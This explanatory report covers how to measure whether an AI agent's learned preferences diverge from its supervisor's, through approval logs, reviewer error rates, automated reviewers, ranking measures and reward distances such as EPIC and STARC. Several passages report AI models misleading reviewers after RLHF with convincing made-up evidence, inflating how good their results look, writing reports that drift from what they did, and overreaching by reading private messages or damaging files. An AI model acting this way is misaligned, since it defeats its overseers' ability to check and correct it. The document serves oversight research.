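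Bıyık and colleagues ran user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method per task, in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on every task, and on both simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those answers. The studies were small, and the method depends on an accurate model of when people make mistakes. The 2019 paper claimed a mathematical guarantee for picking one question at a time by information gain, but Bıyık and colleagues dropped that claim from the 2020 article.

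The method also has a stopping rule, which is to stop when no question's information gain exceeds the penalty for asking it. A tester who is looking for divergence can often stop sooner. On the four routes, knowing that the dispatcher prefers P to Q and Q to R settles the whole order. Both gaps are four minutes, wide enough to settle with a few repeats. Questions chosen this way are deliberately unrepresentative, so they can't show how often the agent and supervisor disagree at work. Measuring that requires random sampling.

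### How often people repeat their answers

A tester can't directly observe how often a supervisor's answers are right, but can ask the same question again and see whether the answers match. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between pairs of gambles, four times for each pair. Two answers to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. Chen and Liu give a typical range of 75–85% for risky choices and cite a 2001 study by Hey. Spicer and colleagues report 89.8% for Hey's study, but that figure covers only consecutive rounds, and people are more consistent over short gaps.

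Suppose a person has a fixed preference and each answer is right with probability a, independently of the others. Two answers then match with probability a² + (1 − a)². At the 80% accuracy in the route example, answers would match only 68% of the time. A match rate of 75–85% implies that about 85–92% of answers are right.

People are less likely to repeat a choice when the options are close. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated their choice in 70.8% of cases when they valued the two options nearly equally. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI responses, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where their original preference had been slight. That is close to chance, so the tester should treat a slight preference as a probable tie.

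Consistent answers can still be wrong. With practice, people in Spicer and colleagues' experiments became more consistent and increasingly followed simple rules of thumb, but their choices did not bring better expected payoffs. Similarly, a dispatcher who answers fifty route questions in a row may start always picking the route without the school. Those answers would look like a very high w, but the dispatcher may only be tired.

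Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish people who have no opinion but answer anyway from people who form one on the spot, based on whatever the question makes prominent. In ratings of how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The result can therefore depend on whose answers are counted, but the new verdicts are not necessarily better, since the filter may also have removed people with a particular point of view.

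The remedy is to build checks into the questionnaire. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed annotators some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, and included pairs of identical responses to see whether they noticed. Hesitation is another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among people who went back and forth between the two options at least twice. If a dispatcher does this with P and Q, the hesitation may be more informative than the final choice.

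### Written instructions or observed choices

A company that wants an agent to follow a supervisor's preferences can give it either the supervisor's written description of them or some of the supervisor's past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods with 267 people. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a financial reason to write good instructions. Afterwards they made 13 new choices, which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

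| What Claude received | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is small but statistically clear. The 65% baseline matters more for interpreting it, because an agent can get that far just by knowing what people generally choose. Instructions added six points to that, and choices added nine. Some of the remaining errors were probably unavoidable, since people do not always repeat their own choices.

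Two choices did as well as the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from the easy pairs brought the match rate only to 68%. One lottery in each easy pair was clearly better, so most people would probably choose it whatever their tastes. Selecting questions by information gain favors a different kind of easy question, one whose answer is obvious to each person but differs between people.

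Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Claude's descriptions of people's choices worked about as well as the choices themselves, so text can convey these preferences. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When asked which of the two agents should act for them, people did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. A supervisor's confidence in a written policy is therefore poor evidence that the policy describes what they want.

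The experiment covered only gambles for money, whereas a delivery policy may include facts that a handful of choices would never reveal, such as a street that floods. It makes sense to collect both instructions and past choices and look for conflicts, because models resolve them differently. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

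### When supervisors disagree

Suppose ten dispatchers compare P with Q and seven prefer P. An agent that always drives P agrees with 70% of them, and no agent can do better on that pair. Over many pairs, the highest possible agreement is the average share of supervisors on the majority side.

Calculating this limit from a few people's answers tends to overestimate it. If three people flip coins, at least two always agree, and the average majority share is 75%, yet no agent could predict more than half of their next answers. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, building the prediction from one group and scoring it on the other. With the dispatchers, the tester would take the majority answer from one half and count how often the other half agrees. For coin flips, this gives the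 correct limit of 50%. Very small groups can make the estimate too low, because the majority of two or three people sometimes chooses the answer that is less popular overall. If an agent scores clearly above the limit, the paper treats this as a sign of a measurement fault, such as leaked answers, rather than superhuman performance.

The limit doesn't show why people disagree. Some dispatchers may be inconsistent, which the repeated questions will reveal. Others may understand the question differently, for example by counting a school only during term time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repetition can't detect this, because someone can consistently apply a meaning the tester didn't intend. The tester has to ask people how they understood the question and then reword it.

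The remaining disagreement is between stable opinions. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method that estimates each annotator's stable opinion and compares a model's predictions with each one separately. This comparison drastically lowered the models' reported performance on socially contested tasks, because a single majority label had hidden the annotators who disagreed with it.

Pooling answers causes a similar problem in training. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled answers can't distinguish five dispatchers firmly on each side from ten who don't care, so the tester should store answers under each supervisor's name. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled answers can't even distinguish unanimity from an even split. That is too strong for a Bradley–Terry model,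 since a unanimous vote produces a large difference in score and an even split produces none.

If seven of the ten dispatchers have a w of 10 and the other three have a w of 4, the agent ranks all four routes exactly as those three would. Asking more questions won't settle whether the agent has diverged, because the company has to decide whose judgement counts.

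## Checking how much an approval reveals

Once a company has decided whose judgement counts, the easiest record of that judgement to obtain is usually a log of approvals. Suppose the dispatcher accepted 977 of the agent's last 1,000 routes. Call a route bad if the dispatcher would have rejected it after a careful look with full information. The log would look like this if 100 routes were bad and the dispatcher rejected 14 of them, along with 9 good routes by mistake. Then 86 of the 977 approved routes, or 8.8%, would be bad. Approval would lower the chance that a route was bad only from 10% to 8.8%, so it would reveal almost nothing about the route's quality.

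A more careful dispatcher who caught 90 of the 100 bad routes, and wrongly rejected the same 9 good ones, would have approved only 901 routes, of which 10, or 1.1%, would be bad. The approval rate is lower, but each approval is much better evidence that a route is good. To interpret the log, a tester needs the detection rate (the share of bad actions that the supervisor rejects) and the false-rejection rate (the share of good actions that the supervisor rejects), neither of which is in the log.

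### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they do sometimes object. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, which even a careful user would nearly always approve.

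To see how people respond to unsafe commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, an AI model that checks each action in the user's place, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had stopped.

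The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. However, Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

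The study has other limits. The testers were hired and worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. A developer with a live database to lose might read more carefully, but the difference would have to be very large to make a 97% approval rate reassuring. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results to support making the classifier the default.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions served the assigned tasks, and the other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Their job was easier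 than that of Anthropic's testers because they had only 18 actions to review, each described in plain language.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. In the case-by-case group, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant make that call, and many of them may have been glad of it. If the call is excluded, the approval rate for overreach drops to 32%.

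People who review their agents' code carefully may still approve actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%. It was higher among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the survey can't show how many bad actions got through. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do, so most would have trouble finding out how many bad actions they had approved.

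Some actions in a log were never approved by anyone. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or turned off permission prompts for shell commands. Actions that ran under these settings belong in a separate column because nobody judged them.

### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

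Rejections come from two sources, bad actions that the supervisor catches and good actions that the supervisor rejects by mistake:

observed rejection rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-rejection rate

The true rate is the share of proposed actions that are bad. Solving for it gives:

true rate = (observed rejection rate − false-rejection rate) / (detection rate − false-rejection rate)

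Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test. The table applies it to an observed rejection rate of 3%. The middle column uses the overall detection rate of Anthropic's testers. The other two use the testers' rate after 50 prompts and the classifier's rate.

| False-rejection rate | True rate at 5% detection | True rate at 13.6% detection | True rate at 89% detection |
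|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 22% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 33% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is arithmetic, not an estimate for Claude Code or any other product. The 3% comes from real users deciding about mostly routine commands, while the 13.6% comes from hired testers facing a clearly dangerous command. The table still shows that an approval rate of 97% is possible whether none of the actions are bad or most of them are.

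Both error rates have to come from the supervisor, screen and workload that produced the log. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave people a plain approval prompt in an experiment where half of the requests were bad. Participants wrongly rejected 8.3% of the good requests, more than twice the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject, presumably because people become more suspicious when bad requests are common. Putting 8.3% into the formula with a 3% rejection rate produces a negative answer.

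A tester also needs many test cases. If the dispatcher catches 3 of 20 known bad routes, the detection rate is 15%, but its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the dispatcher rejects 3% of all routes and never rejects a good one, the true rate of bad routes could be anywhere from 8% to 93%. Catching 27 of 200 narrows that range to between about 16% and 33%. The false-rejection rate has to be measured even more precisely, because a change of one percentage point can halve the estimate. A company that needs a dependable figure is usually better off auditing a random sample of actions than trying to correct for errors in the dispatcher's clicks.

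### When a bad action looks good

Even a rested and conscientious supervisor will approve a bad action that looks good. Lang and colleagues, who described the assistant that hid its error messages, analysed what happens when an agent learns from such approvals. They assume that a person uses whatever is visible to estimate how well the agent did, then gives feedback based on that estimate. Training therefore favours the behaviour that gets the best estimate. They prove that, if events fully determine what the person sees, an agent that is optimal under this training but not by the person's true standard must have at least one of two faults.

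They call one fault deceptive inflation, making results look better than they are, and the other overjustification, giving up something of real value to make good work visible. Scott Emmons, a coauthor, explained both to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* by describing a child whose parents want the house cleaned. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, or take a detour through the living room so the parents see the broom.

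The routing agent can have either fault without intending to mislead. On a screen that shows only travel times, Q looks better than P, so training on the dispatcher's approvals will favour Q. Now suppose Q is closed and the dispatcher, suspecting hidden schools, mentally adds five minutes to any route not proven to avoid them. P, which takes 30 minutes, then seems to take 35. Training therefore favours a 33-minute route past a camera that proves there was no school, and every trip takes three minutes longer than necessary. Collecting more approvals won't necessarily fix this. Lang and colleagues show that in some realistic cases the feedback can't determine what the person wants, even if the developer knows exactly how the person interprets the screen.

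In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the problem on people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

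| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of that task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't checking less carefully. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the reviewers wrote. On the questions, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Models trained with a reward for actual correctness misled people far less often, so the flawed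 reward seems to be the cause. The models were small by today's standards and the reviewers had little time, so the sizes of these effects may be different in a current agent.

This fault is worrying because it looks like an improvement in an approval log. In the first row of the table, the detection rate falls from 59% to 35%. If 20% of outputs were wrong both before and after training, and reviewers never rejected a correct one, rejections would drop from 11.8% to 7% of outputs. A detection rate measured before retraining therefore shouldn't be used afterward.

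Supervisors also don't see much of the work that current agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and an AI model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Any summary leaves things out, so this doesn't show that the agents were hiding anything. But the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done, so a supervisor who approves work based on such a report is partly approving the plan.

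### Making approvals more informative

Planted test items measure the detection rate directly. The tester mixes routes that experts have judged bad into the dispatcher's ordinary queue and counts how many the dispatcher rejects. Mixing in routes known to be good gives the false-rejection rate. The software must never send out a van when the dispatcher approves a planted route. Anthropic's software kept approvals of planted items from having real effects by changing only the text. Spreading the items over the shift shows whether the dispatcher catches fewer bad routes in the last hour than in the first.

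The planted routes should resemble mistakes the agent might really make. A dispatcher who rejects a route through a lake might still not notice that another route passes a school. Planted routes should also be rare, because a dispatcher who sees a bad route every few minutes will look harder than usual. It is fair to tell supervisors that the queue contains tests, as long as they don't know which items are tests.

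In a blind second review, another supervisor judges the same action without seeing the first decision. The second supervisor shouldn't see the agent's justification either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the developers included the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager behaviour.

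A second review can also show roughly how much both reviewers missed. Suppose one dispatcher correctly rejects 20 routes, another correctly rejects 25, and 10 routes are on both lists. The first dispatcher caught 10 of the 25 that the second found, or 40%. If that share holds for all bad routes, there are 20 / 0.4 = 50 of them, and both dispatchers missed 15. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. Anthropic's study can be used to check the method because the true total is known. Testers stopped 143 commands, the classifier stopped 937, and 137 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 978. The actual number was 1,053. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same things, as two dispatchers looking at the same screen probably would.

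The first reviewer benefits from seeing better evidence beside the request. Many approval prompts show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and traced 31 partly to prompts of this kind. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code is in that script.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the evidence matters. In one of their cases, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request sounds harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen, and each volunteer made 12 decisions.

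| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Rearranging them may have reduced bad approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With both of the fuller screens, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Seeing more evidence also took people more time and led them to reject a few good requests. For the dispatcher, the minutes and schools for Q and P would fit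 on one line.

The evidence shouldn't come from the agent's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface whose notes relied on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the interface repeated the error. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise the results, a design meant to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A vehicle tracker and a map of schools are safer sources for the dispatcher's screen.

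The remaining remedy is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when a risk score selected 64% of the actions for review. This result follows from the decline Turan assumed, which nobody has yet fitted to data from real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at 17%, so even a short queue wouldn't have made them reliable.

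Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. That isn't quite comparable with the 40.3% in the case-by-case group, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that participants would probably have rejected. Even counting those, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. People felt equally in control in both groups, so a supervisor's sense of control can't replace a measured detection rate.

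A larger decision helps if it settles a question about trade-offs. Asking the dispatcher once a month whether avoiding a school is worth ten minutes replaces hundreds of clicks on single routes and reveals much more about w. Claude Code users readily reject plans, which suggests that people think harder about bigger proposals, although a plan also contains more to object to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating people between tasks and giving oversight to those with the expertise to judge the work.

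### Replacing the person with an automated reviewer

If people catch so little, a company may prefer to let software approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's study is the strongest evidence for doing so. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

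An automated reviewer also interrupts people far less than manual approval does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex needs no permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have required 720 prompts. Some users would have switched those prompts off, so without an automated reviewer they would realistically have had no review at all.

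A 99% approval rate is as ambiguous from software as from a person. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were bad, but so would a poor reviewer if many more were bad and it missed most of them. Software reviewers also need to be tested with planted items, and retested after every update, because their standards may have changed.

The classifier's 89% may also overstate its performance, since it comes from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. That is a serious weakness for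 detecting divergence, which depends on judging what the user would accept. Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Combining software with a person doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a third group of Yan's participants, a model screened the actions first. It cleared eight that the tasks required and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. The participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

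An automated reviewer is a reasonable way to stop obviously dangerous actions, especially where people have stopped reading the prompts. It can't replace the supervisor as a source of evidence about the supervisor's preferences. In OpenAI's sample, a person was asked about only three of the 10,000 actions, so the log would contain almost no human judgements to compare with the agent's ranking. A company that hands approvals to software should use some of the time it saves to audit randomly chosen actions, including ones the software approved.

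## Measuring how far two rankings differ

Suppose an audit shows that the dispatcher's considered ranking of four routes is P, Q, R, T, while the agent's log shows Q, P, R, T. How serious the difference looks depends on the measure. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, is 0.67 here because the rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs of routes. A measure that compares only first choices would show no agreement, because the van takes Q every time when the dispatcher prefers P.

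### Four measures on four routes

The share of pairs ordered differently is the chance that the agent and the supervisor disagree about two options picked at random. Here it is one pair in six, or 17%. To handle ties, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) counts a reversed pair as one disagreement and a pair that only one side ranks as tied as half a disagreement.

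Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, measures how similar two orders are. Without ties, it is the number of pairs on which the two sides agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For the routes, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which means the two sides agree on 83% of pairs, not 67%. Identical orders score 1, reversed orders score −1 and unrelated orders score about 0.

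A version for data with ties, tau-b, is:

tau-b = (A − D) / √((A + D + X)(A + D + Y))

A is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, D is the number on which they disagree, X is the number that only the agent ties, and Y is the number that only the supervisor ties. If the dispatcher calls P and Q "about equal", A is 5, D is 0 and Y is 1, so tau-b rises to 0.91. A supervisor who overuses the "about equal" button can therefore make an agent look better than it is.

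Top-choice disagreement is the share of situations in which the agent's first choice differs from the supervisor's. Their first choices differ whenever these four routes are available.

Regret is how much worse the agent's choice is than the best available one, by the supervisor's values. For the dispatcher, Q comes to 34 minutes and P to 30, so the regret of choosing Q is 4 minutes. Calculating regret requires the dispatcher's w as well as the ranking. Q comes to 24 + w, so its regret is w − 6, and if the dispatcher's answers only narrow w to between 8 and 12, the regret is between 2 and 6 minutes.

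Regret is also less affected by an inconsistent supervisor. A dispatcher who sometimes reverses close calls will disagree with even a perfect agent, which inflates top-choice disagreement. These reversals add little to regret, because the options in a close call are nearly equal in value.

### Why errors at the top matter most

The van drives only one route, so an error below first place has no effect while the first choice is available. The table compares three agents' rankings with the dispatcher's, which is P, Q, R, T.

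| Agent's order | Pairs reversed | Tau | Regret | Regret if P is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, P, R, T (w = 4) | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| P, R, Q, T (w = 16) | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 minutes |
| P, T, R, Q | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 minutes |

The first two agents have the same tau, but only one of them drives the wrong route on an ordinary day. The third agent has a tau of 0, meaning no overall correlation, but makes no mistakes until P closes. If P is closed one day in ten, the three agents' average regrets are 3.6, 0.4 and 1.2 minutes, so the third agent does better than the first, even though the first gets five pairs right.

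*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example that also has a tau of 0.67. A person ranks a safe trip first, then staying parked, then a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, then a certain crash. The reward function reverses the middle two. A car that can make the safe trip will still choose it, but one that can't will take the gamble rather than stay parked.

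A swap at the top of a ranking lowers tau even less when the list is long. An agent that swaps only the best two of ten routes reverses one of 45 pairs, for a tau of 0.96. If it does this on each of a thousand trips, the average tau is still 0.96, even though the agent picks the second-best route every time.

Searching through more candidates makes this worse. An agent that picks the highest score tends to pick options whose scores are mistakenly high, and a wider search finds more of them. Suppose an agent ranks a thousand routes correctly, except for one that goes under a bridge too low for the van, which it ranks first. It chooses that route, even though at most 0.2% of the pairs are reversed. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that regret can be arbitrarily large while the share of reversed pairs shrinks to zero. Their proof needs rewards with no upper limit, so it doesn't apply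 when the worst possible mistake is a few minutes' delay.

The gap between the measures is also large in tests of reward models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four responses in different styles, each set with a prompt that suited only one response. The best models preferred the right response in about 70% of two-way comparisons but ranked it first in about 49% of cases. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. If errors in the three comparisons were independent, a model with 70% accuracy would rank the right response first about 34% of the time, rather than 49%, so the errors cluster to some extent. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the figures might differ for real users.

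Pairwise accuracy is still useful for choosing between versions of a model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared three ways of training reward models, and pairwise accuracy ranked them in the same order as accuracy at picking the best of four. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with higher accuracy generally led to lower regret, but how strongly the two were related depended on where the tested responses stood in the ranking. Pairwise accuracy can suggest which of two agents is better, but it doesn't show how often the better one makes a wrong choice.

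Some versions of tau give more weight to the top positions. With the weights in an example from *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026), swapping the first two of four items counts sixteen times as much as swapping the last two. But *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) warns that when a scheme multiplies the weights of the two positions, exchanging a top item with a low one in a long list has little effect on the coefficient, though this could be the most serious mistake. It is simpler to report top-choice disagreement alongside ordinary tau.

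### Removing differences that don't affect behaviour

All four measures cover only options that someone has compared. A tester who has the agent's reward function and another fitted to the supervisor's answers can compare the two directly, including on roads the van has never used. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why this is worth doing. If a user prefers A to B to C and an agent has learned A, C, B, the agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then it chooses C, the worst option.

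The raw numbers can't be compared directly, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Counting the van's costs in seconds multiplies every number by 60 and changes no decision. Shaping is harder to spot. Developers often add a bonus for progress to speed up training. If each place has a number Φ, called its potential, the shaped reward for moving from s to s′ is:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

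Here a is the action, and γ is the discount, which sets how much less a later reward counts. For the van, let γ be 1 and let Φ be minus the distance left to drive, in kilometres. The depot is 15 km from the customer, and the first junctions on P and Q are 12 km and 8 km from the customer. The first roads take 5 and 9 minutes, so their original rewards are −5 and −9. The bonuses of 3 and 7 bring both to −2. But over the whole trip each route gains 15, so the totals for P and Q change from −30 and −28 to −15 and −13, and the agent still prefers Q by two minutes.

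### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both scaling and shaping. The first step rewrites each reward in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E means an average, and S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average for leaving s′. A shaping bonus that raises the reward for reaching s′ lowers the reward for leaving it, so the two changes cancel. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

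The second step is to sample moves from a distribution, called the coverage distribution, and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards on those moves. Multiplying one reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The four routes share a start and a destination, so shaping can't change how their totals compare, and the second step needs only those totals. Gleave and colleagues use this shortcut as a baseline and show that it can fail when trips start in different places. The dispatcher's costs of 30, 34, 38 and 46 and the agent's costs of 30, 28, 38 and 40 have a correlation of 0.86 and a distance of 0.26. For an agent with a w of 7, the distance is 0.12, even though that agent ranks all four routes correctly. Because the distance depends on the sizes of the costs, it can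 reveal a wrong weight before that weight reverses the order of any two routes.

EPIC also limits regret. If one agent is optimal for the supervisor's reward and another for the learned reward, the second agent's regret is at most:

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the supervisor's reward. K is a number large enough that K times the coverage distribution gives every move at least as much weight as either agent does at any step. The limit is loose. With a γ of 0.99, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 and then by K and ‖R‖, so the distance is more useful for comparing candidate rewards than for certifying one as safe.

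Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated task in which a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards with distances below 0.07 from the true reward produced agents that performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, while two with distances above 0.5 produced agents that performed poorly. The distances also predicted performance after the researchers moved the wall.

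The choice of coverage distribution can badly mislead the tester. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward they built called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When the sample came from random movements, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of either good learned reward. On an expert's movements, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. A mixture of random and expert movements reached the remote spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397.

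A sample of the van's usual trips has the same weakness, since it would miss a street that the agent's reward wrongly makes attractive. Sampling every conceivable move can also mislead. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. A van can't jump across town, so a reward model's score for that jump is irrelevant. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible moves, which for the van includes closed roads, diversions and unfamiliar streets.

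### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. The calculation puts both rewards in a standard form, divides each by a measure of its size (unless it is zero everywhere), and measures the distance between the results.

STARC's standard form removes a harmless difference between rewards that EPIC's does not. Suppose a level crossing is closed half the time. One reward has a penalty of 2 minutes when the crossing is open and 6 when it is closed, while another has a penalty of 4 minutes either way. Both penalties average 4 minutes, so the two rewards rank every policy the same. STARC treats them as equivalent, but EPIC may not. However, a STARC distance applies only to the environment it was computed for. If trains become more frequent, the two rewards no longer match and the tester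 has to recalculate the distance.

Within a given environment, a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove upper and lower limits on worst-case regret. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the learned reward scores at least as high. The regret is the loss under the supervisor's reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, and some such replacement always has a regret of at least a smaller fixed multiple. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case regret, and vice versa. EPIC provides no lower limit, and its upper limit depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies hardly differ.

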